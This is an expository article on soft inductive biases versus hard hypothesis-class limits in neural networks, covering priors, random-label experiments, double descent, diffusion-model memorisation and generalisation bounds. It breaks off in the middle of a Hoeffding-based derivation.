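# Soft Inductive Biases and Hard Hypothesis-Class Limits in Large Neural Networks

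## Hard limits, soft preferences and priors

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever leads a learning system to one general rule rather than another when its examples fit both. It can be a hard limit, which excludes some rules no matter how much data the system sees, or a soft bias, which favours some rules over others without excluding any. The distinction goes back to research on small symbolic programs around 1980, and neural networks, the systems behind current language models and image recognisers, have revived interest in it. A large network can represent many rules that fit its training examples, yet it usually settles on one that also works for new examples. Many researchers conclude that preferences rather than limits determine what such networks learn. The claim also matters to linguists because it bears on what a child must already have to learn a language.

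### Why examples never settle the rule

A learner receives inputs paired with outputs, such as messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and must produce outputs for inputs it has not seen. A function assigns an output to every possible input. Each function the learner can represent is a hypothesis, and the set of all of them, which does not depend on the data, is the hypothesis space (or hypothesis class).

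*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), illustrates the difficulty with a program that predicts on which days someone will enjoy a sport. Six attributes, such as sky, temperature and wind, describe each day. They allow 96 different days, and so 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) ways of dividing the days into enjoyable and not enjoyable. Suppose the learner starts with all of these divisions as hypotheses and discards each one that an example contradicts. For any day not in the examples, each remaining hypothesis that classifies the day as enjoyable can be paired with one that classifies it as not enjoyable and agrees on every other day. Both remain because no example covers the day on which they differ. A vote among the remaining hypotheses therefore ties on every unseen day, however many examples the learner has received.

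*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem from the 1990s that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples, 50 per cent, over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. This result depends heavily on giving all problems equal weight, because almost all possible labellings have no pattern. By a bound that the paper cites, fewer than one in 500 strings of bits has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data sets compress far better than that, so a learner that favours regular labellings can beat chance on many of them at once. The theorem shows that some bias is unavoidable, but not that each problem needs its own.

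### Two kinds of bias

Mitchell argued in a 1980 paper that bias is necessary. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote its definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. This definition covers both limits and preferences, but the programs of the time relied heavily on limits. They described concepts in a fixed language, which often allowed only conjunctions such as "sunny and warm". In Mitchell's sport problem, conjunctions can express only 973 of the 2^96 possible divisions, and three examples can rule them all out. No conjunction fits if the person enjoys a sunny day and a cloudy day but not a rainy one, with every other attribute the same. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, explained that a concept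 may be impossible to describe, and therefore to learn, in an unsuitable language. They proposed a framework for extending the language automatically.

The 1997 textbook chapter also defines a learner's bias precisely, as any minimal set of assumptions that, together with the training examples and the new input, is enough to deduce the learner's answer. If a program answers only when all hypotheses consistent with the training examples agree, its bias is the single assumption that the true function lies in the hypothesis space. A hard limit is thus a factual claim about the world. The program's answers are correct if that claim is true and the examples are accurate, but some will be wrong if the claim is false.

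Other learners of the period had no such limit. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its attributes, and with enough tests it can represent any yes-or-no function of them. Tree-building programs generalise because they consider small trees before large ones. *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* (Dietterich and Kong, 1995) accordingly distinguishes absolute bias, the assumption that the target definitely belongs to a designated set of functions, from relative bias, the assumption that it more probably comes from one set than from another. Gordon and desJardins similarly distinguished representational bias, which defines the space of hypotheses, from procedural bias, which fixes the order of search through it. The names that stuck are restriction bias for a hard limit and preference bias for a soft one, and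 the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses both under *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*.

Machine learning researchers have long tended to favour soft preferences over hard limits, also called restriction biases. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of lecture notes on Mitchell's textbook, recommends this as a general rule. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) goes further and calls restriction biases unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The usual argument for a hard limit is that a smaller hypothesis space leaves fewer hypotheses to rule out with data.

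A single training run does not always show whether a bias is hard or soft. Dietterich and Kong ran the tree-building program C4.5 on an artificial problem with six classes, using training sets of 200 examples. They then ran it again, requiring every end point of the tree to hold at least 25 examples. This limited the trees to dividing the inputs into at most eight regions, and the average number of misclassified test points rose from 2,834 to 4,476. The requirement acts as a hard limit at 200 examples, but it would permit 800 regions at 20,000. It is therefore a soft bias by the definition above, though a severe one, because enough data will overcome it.

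### Three learners and eight inputs

Suppose each input is a string of three bits and each output is a single bit. There are eight inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. A teacher labels six inputs according to the rule "copy the first bit": 000, 001 and 010 have output 0, while 100, 101 and 111 have output 1. The other two inputs, 011 and 110, are unlabelled. Four functions fit the six labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining two inputs.

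| Function | Output on 011 | Output on 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: output the first bit | 0 | 1 |
| Exception: output the first bit, except on 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Either-or: output 1 if the first bit is 1 or both the others are | 1 | 1 |
| Switch: output the first bit if the second is 0, otherwise the third | 1 | 0 |

A learner that treats the four functions equally gives even odds on the two unlabelled inputs, so it fits every example but can predict nothing else. A restricted learner whose class contains only the copy rule answers 0 for 011 and 1 for 110 with certainty, and would have done so before seeing any labels. A soft learner admits all 256 functions, but after six labels it gives the copy rule 90 per cent of the remaining weight and splits the other 10 per cent evenly among the three alternatives. It gives output 0 on 011 a probability of 93.3 per cent, with 90 points from the copy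 rule and 3.3 from the exception rule, which also outputs 0 there.

If the copy rule is true, the restricted learner is slightly ahead so far. Then the seventh label shows that the output on 011 is 1. This leaves the restricted learner with no hypotheses, while the soft learner drops the copy and exception rules and moves all its weight to the two remaining rules, either-or and switch.

The soft learner has recovered, but only to even odds on the output for 110, because the two remaining rules had equal prior probability. It now does no better than the learner that never had a preference. A soft bias still helps after its preferred rule has been eliminated only if it also ranks the alternatives. If the prior had given the switch rule 6 per cent and the other two alternatives 2 per cent each, the soft learner would now predict output 0 on 110 with a probability of 75 per cent.

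### Priors

Probability theory puts limits and preferences on one scale. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, fixed before the data come in. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis h in the light of data D:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(h) is the prior probability of h, and P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if h is true. Dividing by P(D), the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over all hypotheses, makes the results add up to one. If the teacher never errs, the likelihood of a three-bit function is 1 when it matches every label and 0 otherwise. The soft learner gives the copy rule 27 times the prior probability of each of the other 255 functions, so the rule starts at 27/282, or 9.6 per cent. Six labels eliminate all but three of the other functions, which raises the copy rule's probability to 27/30, or 90 per cent.

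A hard limit is a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so no data can raise it.

A prior's support is the set of hypotheses with a probability above zero, which are the ones the learner treats as possible. Its mass is how probability is spread over that set, which reflects how likely the learner considers each hypothesis. The soft learner and the learner that treats all hypotheses equally have the same support but make very different predictions because their mass differs.

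The difference between a small prior and a zero prior is clearest when labels can be wrong. If the teacher errs one time in ten, each label that contradicts the copy rule and fits a rival multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). If no labels go the other way, a rival that starts at 27 to 1 against overtakes the copy rule after two such labels, and one that starts at a billion to one against overtakes it after ten. A rival with a prior of zero never catches up, and the restricted learner keeps attributing contrary labels to error instead of running out of hypotheses. A soft bias of a billion to one is therefore much closer to a mild preference than to a hard limit if relevant data keep arriving, although the two would be indistinguishable after only five contrary labels.

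### Parameters, training and spare capacity

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. These numbers are the network's parameters, mostly called weights, and the architecture is the plan of which units feed which. A single unit that outputs 1 whenever its sum exceeds a threshold can compute 104 of the 256 three-bit functions. No setting of its parameters computes the switch rule, so this architecture has a hard limit. Eight such units feeding a ninth, with 41 parameters in total, can compute all 256. Many settings of those parameters give the same function, since reordering the eight units alone can produce up to 40,320 equivalent settings. As Wilson points out, a prior over parameters therefore induces a prior over functions, in which the mass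 of a function is the total probability of the settings that compute it. An architecture can thus make some functions more probable than others without anyone specifying that preference.

Training searches for parameters that fit the examples, usually starting from random values. The loss is a single number that measures the network's errors on those examples, and its gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the parameters, L the loss and η the step size. A sharp threshold gives no useful gradient, so networks trained this way use units whose output varies more gradually. In the three-bit problem, the loss has terms for the six labelled inputs but none for 011 or 110. The trained network still produces an output for both,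 and that output depends on the architecture, the starting values and the path of the descent as well as the six labels.

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training data in many different ways, as in the small case of 41 parameters for six labels. Statisticians traditionally saw this as a danger because it can lead to overfitting. Mitchell's *Lecture slides for textbook Machine Learning* (1997) say that a hypothesis overfits if some alternative makes more errors on the training examples but fewer over the full range of cases. A space that can fit anything contains many hypotheses that overfit, but its size does not determine which hypothesis training will reach. Wilson counts overparameterisation as one way of creating a soft bias, alongside others such as using a polynomial with very many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. Ordinary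 training produces a single function, not a distribution over functions, so describing a network's bias as a prior is a comparison that needs evidence.

### A question that experiments can answer

Every network has both a limit and a preference. Researchers could test the claim that preferences decide what large networks learn by changing each one while keeping the other fixed, and seeing which change alters what the network learns.

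The soft learner shows how the two changes can differ in size. After six labels, it gives output 0 on 011 a probability of 93.3 per cent. Restricting its class from 256 functions to the 104 that a single threshold unit can compute, with relative weights unchanged, raises this to 96.6 per cent, because only the switch rule is removed from the four candidates. Keeping all 256 functions but removing the extra weight on the copy rule lowers it to 50 per cent. The preference matters more here, but only because this limit removed so little weight. A limit that removed only the copy rule would lower the probability to 33.3 per cent. In general, removing functions from a class cannot shift the probability of any prediction by more than the weight those functions held after the data came in, so a hard limit has little effect when the functions it excludes already had little weight.

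Experimenters can rarely change a network's hard limits without also changing its soft preferences, or the reverse. Adding units enlarges the hypothesis space, but it also changes how many parameter settings compute each function, which alters the preference among functions. Changing the training procedure while keeping the architecture fixed comes closer to isolating the preference, because the set of representable functions stays the same.

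Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argue that a large network's inductive bias depends less on the hard limits of its hypothesis space than on the soft constraints inside that space. They compare those constraints to the priors in Bayesian models of language acquisition. Two of the critics, the linguists Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski, reject the contrast between hard limits and soft constraints, arguing that every learner, however soft its preferences, already works within a fixed class of computable hypotheses.

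## Experiments with models that can fit anything

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the size of a network's hypothesis space explains its success. It kept the hypothesis space and training procedure the same but removed the pattern from the data by giving the training images random labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones. Much older models, including polynomials, behave the same way, and their inductive biases are easier to inspect.

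### Random labels

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on it, each with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters, or at least 24 per training image. Two were reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and so apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The researchers also trained a full-sized Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

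With unchanged settings, training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels, even though random labels leave nothing to learn about new images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet.

| Network | Test, true labels, regularised | Test, true labels, unregularised | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
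|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CIFAR-10) | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.00 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (CIFAR-10) | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers (CIFAR-10) | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.00 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer (CIFAR-10) | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 77.84 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks also reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 when the experimenters scrambled each image's pixels differently or replaced the images with random noise. They began to fit these inputs sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

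In further runs, each CIFAR-10 label had a fixed probability of being replaced with a random one. Training error was zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards the 90 per cent expected from guessing. The networks were therefore using whatever pattern remained even as they memorised the wrong labels. Fitting noisy data perfectly while still predicting new data well is usually called benign overfitting, although the term applies only loosely here because test error rose with the noise.

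Fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can assign any numbers to n distinct inputs of d values each. The proof first uses d weights to turn each input into a different number, which puts the inputs in order. It then places a threshold just before each input and gives each threshold a hidden unit that outputs zero up to the threshold and rises linearly after it. Only the first unit is active at the first input, so its output weight can be set to fit that input's label. The second input activates one more unit, whose weight can be set to fit the second label without changing the output for the first input. The remaining weights are set in the same way. For the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less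 than a tenth of the number in their smallest network.

### What follows about the hypothesis space

The gap between training and test error for the unregularised small Inception was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. The hypothesis space was the same in both cases, so no property of the space alone can explain the difference. That includes measures such as the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way.

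The part of the space that training can reach must also be large, because the training procedure was the same in both conditions and it reached functions that fit random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical analysis of the debate. They use it to reject the reply that training can reach only a small part of the space and that this part is what matters.

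The runs with partly random labels show that the networks' hypothesis space contains different functions that fit the same training data. Fitting random labels alone doesn't quite prove this. A straight line can fit any two points at different horizontal positions, but only one line fits each pair. Suppose instead that 40,000 CIFAR-10 images keep their true labels and the other 10,000 get random ones. The networks could fit mixtures like this perfectly, so their hypothesis space contains a function that is right about the 40,000 and wrong about most of the rest. A network trained on the 40,000 alone would be expected to classify most of the rest correctly. Both functions fit the 40,000 equally well, so only a preference can explain why training arrives at the one that generalizes.

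That preference might come from explicit regularisation, meaning anything a designer adds to discourage a model from fitting noise. Zhang and colleagues tested three common forms: data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as shifted crops; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, removing the regularisers lowered test accuracy by about three points for the small Inception and about five for AlexNet. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points to 59.8 per cent, and data augmentation alone recovered 13 of those points. Regularisers did not usually prevent memorisation. Inception V3 still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on, although AlexNet failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit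 regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The claim that it is unnecessary is more convincing for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, though 59.8 per cent is still about 600 times better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

These experiments do not rule out hard limits, because a class could permit every labelling of 50,000 particular images and still exclude many functions over all possible images. Architecture also matters. The small Inception and the perceptron with three hidden layers both fitted every random label, but without regularisation Inception was 33 percentage points more accurate on real test images. Its convolutional design therefore did not improve accuracy by preventing it from memorising the training set.

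### A polynomial that behaves the same way

Wilson argues that there is nothing peculiar to neural networks in these results, and reproduces them with a polynomial:

f(x, w) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

The coefficients w are chosen to minimise a loss with two parts:

L(w) = −log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The first part measures how badly the polynomial fits the data y. The second penalises the size of each coefficient, more heavily for higher-order terms. If γ is 2, for example, a coefficient of 1 adds 4 to the penalty on x² but 32,768 on x¹⁵. When the data lie on a straight line, many high-order polynomials pass through all of them, and the penalty favours the line. When the data bend, the model can still use the higher terms, but they increase the penalty. Restricting the model to a second-order polynomial is the extreme case, a hard limit equivalent to an infinite penalty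 on every term above x².

For numerical data, the first part of the loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², where σ is the assumed size of the noise. When σ is close to zero, any misfit greatly increases the loss. The fitted polynomial then passes through every data point if it can, and the penalty only determines which of those polynomials is chosen. A model can therefore be strongly biased toward simple curves and still fit noise exactly.

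Wilson fitted three models (a second-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with the penalty) to data from three functions of differing complexity. The size of the training set varied, and the results are averages over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both of the others for every function and every amount of data. This result depends on the penalty suiting the functions. If the true curve consisted mainly of its highest-order term, the same penalty would pull the fit away from that curve until there was plenty of data.

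Wilson then raised the polynomial's order to 150. With the penalty, it described both a simple and a complex curve reasonably well, and it also passed through every point of a data set of pure noise. A polynomial with 151 coefficients therefore reproduces the random-label result seen in neural networks.

To match the original experiment more closely, Wilson used a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions under which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This one gives similar outputs to similar inputs, but it can still fit any labelling of distinct images. Repeating his 2020 work with Pavel Izmailov, Wilson fitted it to CIFAR-10 with more and more altered labels. Training error stayed at zero and test accuracy declined steadily, as with the networks. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels, also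 fell. The support of the prior includes both the true and the altered labellings, but much more of its mass lies on labellings with a pattern. A residual network, a common type of deep convolutional network, showed the same decline.

Zhang and colleagues had also tested kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples. With similarity measured on raw pixels, an exact, unregularised fit to CIFAR-10 had a test error of 46 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the unregularised small Inception. The error fell to 17 per cent when they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters. So it is easy to find a model that can memorise noise and still predict, but harder to find one with a preference that suits photographs. Here, convolution with untrained filters supplied much of that preference.

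### Double descent

Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that test error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again as the model grows further. They named this double descent and reported it for a wide range of models. Wilson traces the first published examples to physicists in 1989.

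Linear regression shows what happens at the peak. Suppose there are n noisy data points and d coefficients. When d is less than n, the model usually cannot fit every point. When d equals n, which is the peak, normally only one setting of the coefficients fits every point, noise included, and those coefficients are often very large. A preference among solutions therefore has no effect. When d is greater than n, infinitely many settings fit, and the standard method picks the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Each added coefficient widens the range of solutions to which the preference applies.

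Sterkenburg and colleagues describe Mikhail Belkin's general argument for larger models. If one class of functions contains another, the smoothest function in the larger class that fits the training data perfectly is at least as smooth as the smoothest such function in the smaller class. Larger classes will therefore do better on new data if smoother functions do. That smoother functions do better is an assumption about the data and does not follow from the size of the class.

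The same rise and fall can appear as training goes on, not only as models grow. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out a hypothesis that covers both cases, based on effective model complexity, which is roughly the number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Raising this number should reduce test error while it is well below the size of the training set, but may increase test error when the two are about equal.

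Double descent is less common in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because ordinary practices such as stopping training early remove the peak. Double descent is useful here mainly as a clue to how a larger hypothesis space can improve predictions.

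Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, explain the second descent by counting how many directions in parameter space the data have actually pinned down. They start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The effective dimensionality is

N = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

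where z is a positive constant. A direction with an eigenvalue far above z counts as nearly one, and a flat direction, along which the parameters can change with little effect on the loss, counts as nearly zero. With z = 1, for instance, a model with four parameters and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0 has an effective dimensionality of about 1.9.

Maddox and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network at many widths on CIFAR-100. Test loss fell, rose and fell again as the network widened. Once training loss was low, effective dimensionality closely followed test loss, so the widest networks had more parameters, but the data determined fewer of them. Among networks of different shapes, wide, shallow ones fitted the training data but had high test loss and high effective dimensionality, while deeper ones had lower values of both. Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions take up a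 growing share of the parameter space as a network gets larger, which makes training more likely to find one.

Effective dimensionality has two weaknesses as an explanation. Its value can change when the same function is written with different parameters, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation. It is also measured on networks that have already been trained, so it can describe the solution that training found but does not explain why training found that solution rather than another.

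### What the horizontal axis measures

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the second descent does not contradict the textbook curve. They reran Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that in each case the way parameters are added changes at the peak.

The tree experiment is the clearest. Its horizontal axis counts leaves, the end points of a tree. One tree trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits cannot have more than 10,000 leaves, so Belkin and colleagues continued the axis by averaging the predictions of more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves produced an ordinary error curve with a single minimum, and adding trees only reduced the error. The double descent appeared when they joined the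 two curves end to end, and they could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point. Boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, gave similar results.

Curth and colleagues prove that linear regression has two ways to add parameters, though it seems to have only one. Once the coefficients outnumber the n data points, the minimum-norm solution gives exactly the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step condenses the inputs into n new features without using the labels, and the second fits n coefficients to those features. Adding more raw features improves the condensed ones but leaves the number of fitted coefficients at n. By controlling the two steps separately, they could produce several peaks in test error, as well as a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly.

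This equivalence complicates the contrast between hard limits and soft preferences. Here, a soft preference over a very large class gives the same predictions as a plain fit within a small one, provided the small class may depend on the training inputs. The hypothesis space defined in advance for all data is still the large one.

Curth and colleagues also propose replacing the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. To calculate the effective number, they square and sum the weights for each new input, average these sums over the new inputs, and multiply by n, the number of training examples. A method that averages the k nearest training examples has k weights of 1/k, so its effective number of parameters is n/k. With 10,000 examples, copying the single nearest label counts as 10,000 parameters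 and averaging the nearest ten counts as 1,000. In all three experiments, the effective number stopped rising at the raw parameter count where test error had peaked. When test error was plotted against the effective number, the curve was U-shaped again.

They left deep networks for later work. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later applied the measure to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks do not necessarily use more complex functions on unseen images. Maddox and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. On both accounts, the larger models in the second descent learn functions that are no more complex, so the second descent does not show that complexity becomes harmless.

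The two accounts do conflict over linear regression. Wilson reports that effective dimensionality falls after the peak in a linear model, while Curth and colleagues say it does not. The formula supports Curth and colleagues if the existing features and the constant z stay fixed, because adding a feature then cannot lower any eigenvalue in the sum, so the total cannot fall. The decline Wilson reports presumably depends on how the features or the constant scale as the model grows.

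### Image generators, where a perfect fit means copying

In all these cases, a perfect fit did little harm at worst. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, study diffusion models, which generate images. During training, random noise is added to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Averaged over all possible noise, the training loss is lowest for a function that treats the training images as the only images there are. A model with a perfect fit would therefore produce near copies of the training images and fail to generalise.

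Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. The networks first generated new images and then, with enough training, began to copy their training images. The time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training images. Larger networks started copying sooner, but they also came closer to the distribution of real images before that point. Marion and Wu think this proportional growth largely settles why big commercial models seldom copy, because with so many images, training stops long before copying would begin. They think the more pressing question is what the networks learn before then.

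These runs are further evidence, of a different kind, for the inference drawn from random labels. A single network, trained on a single data set, learns a function that generates new images before it learns one that copies training images. Its hypothesis space contains both functions, so the space cannot explain why the network learns them in that order.

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) examined why overfitting harms diffusion models. They trained networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces, each paired with a fixed number of noise patterns, and derived exact error curves for a simpler model. The networks showed double descent. With 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels and eight noise patterns per image, a network has about 16.8 million values to fit, and test loss peaked at roughly that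 number of parameters. After the peak, however, it levelled off above its earlier minimum. In the simpler model, the second descent went below the first minimum when each image had one noise pattern, as in ordinary regression, but overfitting was already harmful with two. Real diffusion models are trained with a thousand or more noise patterns per image.

According to Urfin and colleagues, the preference that makes overfitting benign elsewhere also operates here, but it favours the wrong function. Among the networks that fit all the noise patterns they have seen, training selects one that would also do well on new noise added to the same images, and the function that does this best is the one that copies. Stopping training early removed the problem. Test loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, and large networks stopped early beat every small network trained to the end. The experiments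 show that a preference can affect what networks learn and still be bad for the task, but they used one data set and models much smaller than current ones, so the exact position of the peak may not carry over.

### Which preference, and where it comes from

If a hypothesis space permits every labelling of the training data, its limits alone cannot explain why a learner finds a function that generalizes well. The random-label experiments establish this, but they are poorly suited to identifying whether the explanation is a preference for small coefficients, smoothness, flatness or short descriptions, because a function that fits noise will tend to look complex by any of these measures.

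Zhang and colleagues found evidence against the simplest candidate, a preference for small norms. Their kernel method always selects the minimum-norm solution, which had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent on a standard set of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 but halved the error. A small norm may guide the choice among perfect fits within one representation of the data, but it does not predict which representation will work better. Wilson built a preference for low-order terms into the polynomial by hand, so the example shows that such a preference is enough to produce benign overfitting, not that networks have a similar one.

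Sterkenburg and colleagues see a deeper gap in the newer explanations, which appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Classical theory proves that small classes of functions generalise reliably, whether or not their members are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, so calling a preference "simplicity" does not explain why it suits photographs or text. One possible answer is that the world itself is simple, though they doubt that such a general claim explains much. Another is that the way people collect and organise data leaves simple patterns in it. Wilson's answer combines the compressibility of real data sets with guarantees that weight each hypothesis by a prior.

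The random-label experiments also cannot show where the preference comes from. They change only the labels, so any of the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure could be responsible. Random convolutional filters cut the error of a kernel method from 46 to 17 per cent, which suggests that the architecture matters. The diffusion models went from producing new images to producing copies with no change except further training, so training can matter too. Neither result measures how much each contributes when an ordinary network learns to classify images.

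## Guarantees based on the size of the hypothesis space and on a prior

A generalisation bound guarantees that a model's error on new data exceeds its training error by no more than a stated amount. Bounds based on the size of the hypothesis space give no useful guarantee for networks that can fit random labels, but bounds based on a prior over that space have given meaningful guarantees for real networks since 2017, including language models with billions of parameters. Wilson treats prior-based bounds as the formal counterpart of soft biases. How far they support that view depends on where the prior comes from and which model the guarantee covers.

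### One guarantee for the whole class

Let R(h) be the expected error of a hypothesis h on new data and R̂(h) its error on n training examples. If someone picks h before seeing the examples, R̂(h) is an ordinary sample average and will be close to R(h) when n is large. This reasoning doesn't apply to training, which picks h for its low error on those same examples. Uniform convergence avoids the problem by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every hypothesis in the class has a training error within ε of its expected error, including whichever hypothesis training selects.

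The size of ε depends on how rich the class is. One measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that output 1 to the right of some threshold on a line and 0 to the left have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot give 1 to the left-hand point of a pair and 0 to the right-hand one. When d is smaller than n, the class can produce at most about (en/d)^d of the 2^n possible labellings of the n examples. ε is then of the order of √(d log(n/d)/n), so the guarantee becomes useful once n is much larger than d.

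Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account. Code the two labels as −1 and +1, and let each σᵢ be the result of a fair coin flip with the same two values. The complexity of the class on inputs x₁ to xₙ is

E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The empirical Rademacher complexity of a hypothesis class is the average agreement between random labels and the hypothesis that fits them best. It is 1 if the class can fit every labelling of the training set. The standard bound on test error adds this number, averaged over possible training sets, to the training error, along with a small term to allow for unlucky samples.

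The random-label experiments in effect estimate Rademacher complexity. A network that fits random labels perfectly has a complexity close to 1, so the bound is vacuous, guaranteeing only that the error is at most about 100 per cent. The VC bound is also uninformative. A class with a VC dimension below n/2 can produce at most half of all yes-or-no labellings of n training examples. A network that fits one random labelling after another can evidently produce nearly all of them, so its VC dimension must be at least n/2, which is too large for a useful bound.

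Other bounds depend on the size of the trained weights instead of the richness of the hypothesis class. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computes one for an 18-layer residual network that misclassified 5.84 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. The bound on the network's error was 4 × 10²¹ per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### Keeping only what training can reach

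Uniform convergence can fail to explain generalization even when the class excludes every function that training would never select. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed linear classifiers and neural networks, trained by gradient descent, whose test error is below a small ε. When they applied uniform convergence only to the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, the guarantee was still larger than 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous.

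In their linear example, each input combines a signal that reveals the label with random noise in a very large number of dimensions. Gradient descent learns the signal, but its weights also absorb the noise in the training inputs. This hardly affects predictions on new inputs, because their noise is almost at right angles to the noise in the weights. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a data set that was just as likely to occur as the original, but the trained classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform convergence bound must also cover this data set, on which the classifier has a sample error of 100 per cent even though its true error is near zero.

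The problem arises when the sample makes a good classifier look bad, which would do no harm in practice. The theorem therefore applies to two-sided guarantees, which limit the gap in both directions. Nagarajan adds in his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why this result does not conflict with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. Learnability is a property of a whole learning problem, while the puzzle about networks concerns one algorithm on one data distribution. An algorithm can do well on photographs without any guarantee for every distribution that could have produced the examples.

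### A separate allowance for each hypothesis

A prior allows the margin to differ between hypotheses, whereas uniform convergence gives them all the same margin. The derivation assumes a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and examples drawn independently from one distribution.

Start with a single hypothesis h, chosen before the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that its training error is misleadingly low:

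P[R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

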